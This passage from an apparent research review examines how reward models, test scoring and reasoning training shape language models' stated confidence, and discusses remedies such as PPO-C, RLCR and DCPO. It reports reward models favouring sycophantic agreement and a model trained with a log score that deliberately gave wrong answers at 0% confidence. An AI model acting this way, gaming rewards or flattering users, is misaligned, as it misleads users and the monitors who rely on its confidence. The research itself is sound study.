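where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a positive number. Raising $s$ by a small amount always raises the reward by $b$ times that amount, so the best statement is always $s = 1$, however likely the answer is to be right. The size of $b$ doesn't matter, because nothing in the formula pulls the other way. A model that followed this incentive perfectly would state 100% every time. Its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, like Model A's.

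Now suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E(s) = -p(1-s)^2 - (1-p)s^2,$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dE}{ds} = 2p(1-s) - 2(1-p)s = 2(p - s).$$

The derivative is positive when $s$ is below $p$ and negative when $s$ is above it, so the best stated confidence is $s = p$. At $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

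Training could also combine a reward for calibration with a bonus for confidence. If the reward is the negative Brier score plus $b\,s$, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of $p + b/2$, up to the maximum of 1. With $b = 0.2$, it would add ten percentage points to every confidence, up to that maximum. A developer could correct most of this by relabelling, as with Model B, but could not distinguish between answers with true probabilities above 90%, because they would all have a stated confidence of 100%. How much harm the bonus does therefore depends on whether anything else in training ties confidence to correctness.

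An experiment by Leng and colleagues comes close to testing the first formula. They trained Llama 3 8B on 20,480 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, using an ordinary reward model. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored that confidence too. They tested the model on six question sets, covering arithmetic, common sense, science, counting, professional knowledge and popular misconceptions.

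When the model answered directly, without reasoning first, its accuracy and ECE added up to between 0.988 and 1.000 on every set, as they would if it stated almost 100% confidence every time. Its average AUROC fell from 0.551 before PPO to 0.506, so its confidence, already a weak guide to which answers were correct, became little better than chance.

The same training had less effect on another model, Mistral 7B, whose average AUROC fell from 0.550 to 0.536. PPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how far a bonus can push confidence. The researchers set this penalty five times as high for Mistral and used a learning rate one fifth as large. These settings may explain the smaller effect, although the two models also differ in other ways.

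Ordinary PPO, with no questions about confidence in the training prompts, had a more mixed effect. Leng and colleagues say it worsens calibration, and it did so slightly for Mistral on most sets. But for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell on four of the six sets when the model answered directly. In separate tests on publicly available models, the researchers found that preference-trained versions stated high confidence scores more often than their instruction-tuned counterparts. Higher accuracy may explain why Llama's ECE still fell, as with the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, since its average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 54.1%.

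### Rewarding confidence only on good answers

PPO-M, one of two remedies that Leng and colleagues proposed, retrains the reward model on altered pairs of responses. The chosen and the rejected response each appear once with a high confidence score and once with a low one, so each pair becomes four responses. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on the chosen response and low confidence on the rejected one.

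The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement from a response and obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains. It then computes the final reward as

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where $w$ controls the strength of the adjustment and $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores. At each step, the new batch counts for 10% of $\Delta$ and the previous value for 90%. The researchers set $w$ to 2. If $\Delta$ happens to be 0.4, a good response with a score of 1.0 and a poor one with a score of −0.2 earn the following rewards.

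| | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good response ($\hat r = 1.0$) | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Poor response ($\hat r = -0.2$) | −0.68 | 0.28 |

Higher confidence now raises the reward for a response that scores above average and lowers the reward for one that scores below average. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly. Each figure is an unweighted average of the paper's results on the six question sets.

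| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with confidence questions | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

PPO-M and PPO with confidence questions used the same training prompts and differed only in the reward model. Changing the reward model reduced ECE by 0.084 and raised AUROC by 0.05. This is direct evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident, at least when the language model is small and trained to state its confidence as a number.

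The remedies also had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama 3 8B got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A larger $w$ improved calibration but made the model slightly worse at following instructions. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87.

Both remedies help a monitor less than one would expect from their ECE figures. Neither raised average AUROC above 0.56, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, PPO-C's AUROC was 0.486, slightly worse than chance. Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering every score. When stating its confidence on TruthfulQA, the model was most likely to give a 10 after ordinary PPO and a 9 after PPO-M.

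Mistral's results on SciQ, a set of science questions, show how far such a shift can go. After PPO-M, Mistral answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.509. Writing "Confidence: 9" after every answer would have given almost the same scores, an ECE of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.5, so the remedy had in effect produced another Model A.

The same idea worked better with direct preference optimization. Leng and colleagues added their confidence terms to that method and tested Mistral 7B with step-by-step reasoning. Average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.657, and average ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.184. Training on the same extra data without the confidence terms raised AUROC only to 0.609, so roughly half the AUROC gain came from the additional training and the rest from the confidence terms.

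### Confidence in approval

PPO-C has a flaw that would remain even if the reward model scored correctness perfectly. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the highest expected reward is always at 0% or 100%. Suppose a response has probability $p$ of scoring 1.0 and otherwise scores −0.2. The expected score is $1.2p - 0.2$, which is above 0.4 whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model that is 55% sure then does best by stating 100%, and one that is 45% sure does best by stating 0%. Under the Brier reward, they would do best by stating 55% and 45%.

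The more serious problem is that $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for the response, and PPO-C never compares the response with a correct answer. If a fluent but false answer scores 1.0, the model receives 1.48 for stating 90% confidence and 0.52 for stating 10%. PPO-M has the same weakness because it treats "chosen" responses as correct and "rejected" ones as wrong. Both responses in a maths pair sometimes reached the same solution by different routes, so Leng and colleagues dealt with this one symptom by dropping pairs with close scores when they built the training data.

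They relied on approval because most requests to an assistant have no answer key, and a method that needed one couldn't train on a request for a polite email or advice on cleaning a car. So their prompt asks the model for its confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of its response. But monitoring for factual errors requires a measure of confidence in accuracy alone. A model trained this way could reasonably state high confidence because people like that kind of answer.

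Reward models can also favour answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested each of their five reward models only on questions where it picked the right answer when the user expressed no view. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the reward models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Combining this result with PPO-C suggests how an audience effect could arise. If agreeing with a mistaken user raises $\hat r$ above the average, the formula gives the model extra reward for agreeing confidently. This is a prediction, since no one in these studies trained a model that way. The effect would also be harder to prevent than the bias against hedging. When Fein and colleagues tried to subtract a direction for agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement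 with correct ones.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests, like reward models, encourage models to sound surer than they should. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. For example, even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

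"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response containing a false claim.

Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is then worth

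$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the random birthday guess has an expected score of about −9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses an equivalent rule in training, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong one. A model should then answer only when its confidence exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

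The argument explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but not why it would put "95%" next to the answer. Right-or-wrong grading ignores any stated confidence, so a model could guess, label the guess "5%" and lose nothing. In the notation used above, $b$ is zero. This grading removes the penalty for bluffing but doesn't push stated confidence up or down. The overconfidence in a bare answer like "15 June" fits this account well, but overconfident percentages need a further cause, such as a biased reward model.

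The result about abstaining follows immediately from the scoring rule, but the mathematics doesn't show that actual models guess because developers train and select them to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues support that claim about the industry by counting tests, not by training models under different rules.

### What people approve of

The reward model explanation depends on people preferring confident answers, and there is some evidence that they do. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people who compared responses for training data were biased against expressions of uncertainty, and traced models' overconfidence to training on human feedback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites later work with a similar finding, and a 2024 experiment in which human raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. If raters miss errors in confident text,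 their choices will reward confidence even when they are trying to reward accuracy.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how people rate assistants that agree with them. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic version supported the user and criticized gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

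All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed sharply on TruthfulQA when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the baseline with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the versions. Each person discussed three policy questions with it: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After statistical adjustment, the objective version scored lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these measures. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views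 at least 72% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, so there may have been little room for more sycophancy to raise the scores.

Discussions with the objective version also left people less sure of their own opinions more often (13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline), though the evidence for an effect is weaker after correction for the number of outcomes tested. In a second experiment, 198 other people used the four versions to get feedback on emails. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

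So an assistant that gave up correct answers under pressure got better ratings than one that mostly kept them. This doesn't show that participants preferred falsehood, because they were discussing matters of opinion and never saw how the assistant did on TruthfulQA. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have rated the objective version lower because of its tone. Naveed and Fain's result supports the idea that approval is a poor guide to accuracy, but they didn't vary how confident the assistant sounded, so it provides little evidence about whether people reward confidence itself.

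The claim that reward models learned this bias from raters is also partly an inference. In PPO-M, changing the preference labels changes which confidence scores a reward model favours, so human choices could have produced the bias. But ordinary preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so raters are unlikely to have taught reward models directly that "Confidence: 9" is better than "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have generalized from people's dislike of hedged wording, or the preference may come from the language models they were built from. These studies don't distinguish between the two explanations.

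The evidence is strongest for the last step, from reward model to language model, because Leng and colleagues changed the reward model and measured the result. They used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Fein and colleagues found the bias in much newer reward models but did not train language models with them. Developers of commercial assistants generally don't publish their reward models or preference data, so applying the explanation to those systems is an extrapolation. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and human approval doesn't affect the score in that training.

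## Whether reasoning training improves or damages calibration

Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check is one of the main ways developers make reasoning models. For example, the model attempts a maths problem and earns 1 point if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, but findings from other tasks seem to conflict on whether such training makes stated confidence more trustworthy.

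### Better than chat models, but still overconfident

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The study used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two tests of factual recall (TriviaQA and NonambigQA), and the maths and non-maths questions from two hard multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and chose one of ten ranges labelled from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

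In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Higher accuracy can't fully explain this advantage. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right, against 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 versus 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 versus 0.643).

To find out which part of the reasoning was responsible, the researchers edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and had the model state its answer and confidence again from the edited text. In one version, they cut the passage about confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed every detour and second thought, leaving only the steps that led directly to the final answer.

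| Reasoning the model saw | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing detours such as exploring alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning damaged calibration the most, so Yoon and colleagues credit these behaviours with improving it. But reasoning without them also reads as more certain. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends on what the model has just written, but it is weaker evidence that exploring alternatives gave the model new information about the answer.

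Removing the hedges worsened calibration but improved discrimination. Without them, the model almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence on TriviaQA, and the 95% answers were usually right while the 65% answers usually weren't. This would have made it easier for a monitor to choose which answers to check.

Prompting can also produce this benefit without special training. With three examples of slow reasoning in the prompt, the ordinary GLM-4 model's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

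Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all since superseded, on five question sets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on the easy sets but poorly calibrated on GPQA and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model scored below 40%.

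This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' main result. A reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less so than the assistant it replaced, and Mei and colleagues tested no ordinary assistants for comparison. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B itself rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Calibration improved with more effort on average across the question sets, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that more reasoning made the models more overconfident. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, where accuracy hardly rose, and on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

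When a model gets every question in a set wrong, its accuracy is zero, so its ECE on that set equals its average confidence. A rise is bad for anyone relying on those answers. But a monitor also needs to know whether confidence rose as much on correct answers, which ECE on these questions doesn't measure. Yoon and colleagues also lengthened the reasoning, by adding "Wait" at the end so the model would continue, and found no reliable gain. Both results suggest that extra reasoning helps calibration mainly when it helps the model find the answer.

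Mei and colleagues reduced some of the overconfidence by giving the model its reasoning again in a fresh session and asking how likely the answer was to be right. One model was 75% confident that a commission from the artist Jasper Johns dated to 1961, when the correct year was 1969. Its confidence fell to 20% after it looked for flaws in its reasoning. A neutral request to review the reasoning slightly raised average ECE, while a request to find flaws lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. The method improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking for flaws could also lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which would by itself reduce ECE on a set where most answers are wrong.

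### The same two models on different questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning training improved calibration on some tasks and worsened it on others. The study tested many of the same models as Yoon and colleagues, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives results for one pair of models, first the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and then the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. AIME is an American maths competition for school students, and FreshQA, like SimpleQA, tests factual knowledge.

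| Question set | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Zeng and colleagues | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA | Zeng and colleagues | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
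| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

Much of the conflict is about ECE. The reasoning model's ECE was lower on four of these sets and higher on the other two. Its AUROC was higher on all of them except SimpleQA, where it was 0.004 lower, and this was the only drop in the twelve tests the two studies ran on this pair. So for this pair, reasoning training never noticeably damaged the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, and it improved that ranking a great deal on maths and science.

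Difficulty explains much of the rest. On AIME, the ordinary assistant's accuracy and ECE add up to about 85%, and the reasoning model's to about 90%. These sums equal average confidence if both models were overconfident at every confidence level. In that case, the reasoning model's accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already high and did not fall, much as on Humanity's Last Exam. On SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, the sum rose from about 68% to 77% with almost no gain in accuracy.

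Difficulty doesn't explain everything, since accuracy was fairly similar on NonambigQA and FreshQA but ECE moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues let models decline to answer and calculated ECE only on the questions they attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492 questions across SimpleQA and FreshQA, while the reasoning model declined 76. The Instruct model's ECE therefore left out many questions it might have answered badly. One study also asked for confidence as a labelled range, and the other as a plain score. Neither study tested the other's factual questions, so the remaining difference could come from the questions, the prompts or both.

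Model size also matters. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 on both factual sets. On SimpleQA, R1's ECE was 0.324 against V3's 0.515, and its accuracy was 29.7% against 21.4%. But like the other reasoning models, R1 declined far fewer questions, 81 against V3's 480, so a monitor that treats "I don't know" as a warning would get fewer warnings from all of these models.

### Why a reward for correctness leaves stated confidence alone

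R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from written examples. Reinforcement learning on checked answers usually works by a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

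A right answer gets the same reward, +0.58, whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence, just as right-or-wrong grading on a test ignores confidence. Training can still change the model's stated confidence, because it updates the weights that produce those statements, but nothing makes the changes track correctness.

Results from this kind of training are mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that AUROC on AIME was 0.813 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.928 for Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which is the same model with further reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition maths problems. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, though its ECE improved from 0.435 to 0.372.

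Token probabilities are different, because training makes a rewarded response more likely by raising the probabilities of its tokens. Ma and colleagues found that average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They argue that rewarding correctness must eventually produce a model that puts all its probability on a single correct response. But they prove only that such a model would get the best possible score, and a model that spread its probability over a hundred correct responses would score just as well.

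Their main evidence that this training worsens overconfidence also comes from token probabilities, where positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure is a version of ECE that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. For stated confidence, it fell from 0.426 to 0.363, so a monitor reading the model's stated percentages would not have seen the increase.

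### Adding calibration to the reward

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the confidence statement. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, an answer with stated confidence $s$ earns

$$r = z - (s - z)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best stated confidence is $p$, as with any proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then

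$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$, so the model still does best by finding the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules would not preserve that incentive. The logarithmic score adds $\ln s$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-s)$ to the reward for a wrong one, where $s$ is the stated confidence. If the model has a one-in-three chance of being right and states that confidence, its average reward is about −0.30. It would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1.

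*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. It got nothing right and had an ECE of 0.00. The model trained with the Brier penalty got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that methods like RLCR face a fundamental conflict, because the changes to a model that make it more accurate tend to make an overconfident model's calibration worse. Suppose right responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Making the confident responses less likely would lower the model's average confidence, but it would also remove more right responses than wrong ones. To state this formally, they compare the direction in which training should move the model to improve accuracy with the direction that improves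 calibration. The inner product of the two directions is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi),$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $c$ is average confidence, $R$ is correctness and $\varphi$ is the confidence of each response. For an overconfident model, raising $c$ increases the loss, so the product is negative whenever confidence and correctness are positively related. A negative product means that the directions oppose each other.

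The calculation holds the model's accuracy fixed when it works out how to reduce the calibration loss. But replacing a wrong response with a right one also raises accuracy, which narrows the gap. Counting that effect, with the loss set to the squared difference between average confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, changes the inner product to

$$2(c - a)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi)\bigr].$$

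Since $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, and for an overconfident model this product is never negative. The conflict therefore comes from treating accuracy as a fixed target. RLCR avoids this by scoring each confidence statement against the answer the model has just given.

RLCR could still slow learning in another way. At a stated confidence of $s$, the reward for a right answer is $2s$ higher than for a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, so the incentive to get a hard question right may be weak once the model has learned to state low confidence on it. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

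Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, avoids any such interference by training the two parts of a response separately. Correctness determines the advantage for the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward determines the advantage for the confidence statement. That second reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and the target

$$\lambda \bar z + (1 - \lambda) z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the share of right answers among the model's attempts at the question and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If six of eight attempts are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one.

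Plain distance isn't a proper scoring rule, however. A model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would do best by stating 87.5% every time, because that is the target for most attempts, even though only 75% of all its attempts are right.

### Two tests of the same methods

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested RLCR and DCPO on the same model, Qwen3-8B. The two papers used overlapping but different sets of maths problems. Wang and colleagues also used eight sets outside maths, most of them factual questions. All the results below use stated confidence.

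| Training | Accuracy, maths (Ma) | ECE, maths (Ma) | Accuracy, maths (Wang) | ECE, maths (Wang) | ECE, other tasks (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.324 |

Both papers found that a reward for calibration greatly reduces ECE on maths, but they disagree about whether it reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues emphasize AIME 2024, where RLCR got 32.8% right and correctness-only training got 40.0%. That exam has only 30 problems, and RLCR was ahead on three of their five maths sets, but it was behind on all three of their coding tests, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from RLCR on maths, where it also had a higher AUROC than DCPO (0.824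 versus 0.782). Training accuracy and calibration separately may help in some setups, but the evidence doesn't show that combining them in one reward always creates a conflict.

The results in the last column are similar to Zeng and colleagues' results. Training on maths with a reward only for correctness reduced ECE on maths but increased it on mostly factual questions. Adding a calibration reward lowered ECE on both, but it was still more than twice as high outside maths as on maths.

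Wang and colleagues blame part of the remaining error on the model's habits before reinforcement learning, which they call its confidence prior. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward statements that the model actually tries. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards or away from that value is

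$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all the values it might state. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other one. Under the Brier penalty, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated each value half the time.

This may explain why a strong hard-easy effect remained after RLCR training. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

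Their remedy, CalibSFT, broadens the range of stated confidence before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and give each one a confidence target like DCPO's. They then fine-tune the model on an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence statement from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 outside maths, and its AUROC rose to 0.863 and 0.713 respectively. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also nearly halved ECE outside maths, but its confidence became less useful for finding errors there, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

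### Cautious wording in the reasoning itself

People who read a model's reasoning may take its hesitations as signs of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence signals, not whether it matches correctness. A language model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these scores with three internal estimates, based on hidden states, token probabilities and agreement between repeated continuations.

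One experiment compared two small assistant models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, Llama 3.1 8B's language became more hesitant after this training, with decisiveness falling from 0.804 to 0.463, but its internal confidence, estimated from hidden states, rose from 0.841 to 0.888. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with decisiveness falling from 0.959 to 0.584 and internal confidence rising slightly.

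The hesitation may still be useful to a monitor. The internal estimate could be overconfident, and Gani and colleagues didn't measure whether the hedged reasoning led to more wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment shows that hedges can affect the confidence a model states at the end, which was better calibrated with the hedges than without them.

Prompts asking for more faithful wording raised accuracy but barely changed how well wording matched internal confidence. The estimates of internal confidence were also inconsistent with one another. Across whole responses, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.104 with the estimate from agreement between continuations, so whether the same reasoning looked faithful could depend on the estimate used.

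## What models say and what their internal signals show

Gani and colleagues compared the wording of a model's reasoning with its internal confidence signals. A stated number is easier to compare with those signals. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated numerical confidence with token probabilities in 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families (16 base models and 14 assistants). They mainly tested whether the two measures agree, not whether either was accurate. A model whose stated confidence matched its token probabilities exactly could still be overconfident by both measures.

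The models did eight multiple-choice tasks, such as judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and answering MMLU questions. They gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, without reasoning first. The internal signal was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 1. Leaving out the reasoning avoids a problem Michael and colleagues had, where an option's probability rose close to 1 once the written reasoning had named it.

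Within a task, the correlation between token probabilities and stated confidence averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.135, token probabilities account for about 2% of the variation in stated confidence.

Stated confidence and token probability were much more strongly correlated when each was averaged over whole tasks. Across all combinations of task, model and prompt, the correlation between these averages was 0.483. But much of this came from the assistants having higher values on both measures. The correlation was 0.261 among base models alone and −0.005 among assistants. A monitor has to choose between individual answers, so the lower per-question correlation is the relevant one.

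| | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Per-question correlation | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two signals | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance, but the assistants' higher ECE is very unlikely to be. The higher ECE fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that assistants are worse calibrated than their base models. The base models' prompts included worked examples with confidence scores between 4 and 6, while the assistants' prompts included a single example score of 2, which if anything should have lowered the assistants' scores.

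Zhang and colleagues also report that the two signals agree more on easier tasks, but across the eight tasks this trend could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only when they left out Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names. On that task the models had low accuracy but the two signals agreed closely, which shows that agreement is a poor guide to correctness.

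### Semantic entropy

Open questions have no option letters, and the probability of a full sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. For two sets of open questions, Zhang and colleagues therefore used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled five answers to each question. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer.

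The probability of a group $g$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and each answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(g) = \sum_{a \in g}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T_a} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of answer $a$, and $T_a$ is the number of tokens in that answer. With $K$ groups, the researchers then estimated the entropy as

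$$\mathrm{SE} \approx -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(g_k).$$

The entropy is 0 when one meaning has all the probability, 0.69 when two meanings are equally likely, and 1.61 when five are. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so the researchers reversed its sign before comparing it with stated confidence.

The results depended heavily on the questions. Averaging the paper's figures for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models gives a correlation on TriviaQA of 0.40 for the assistants and 0.19 for the base models. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the averages were 0.08 and −0.03. The prompts may have weakened the link, because the researchers put random confidence scores after the example answers. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so it may have given scores unrelated to its own answers.

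### Why bunched scores carry little information

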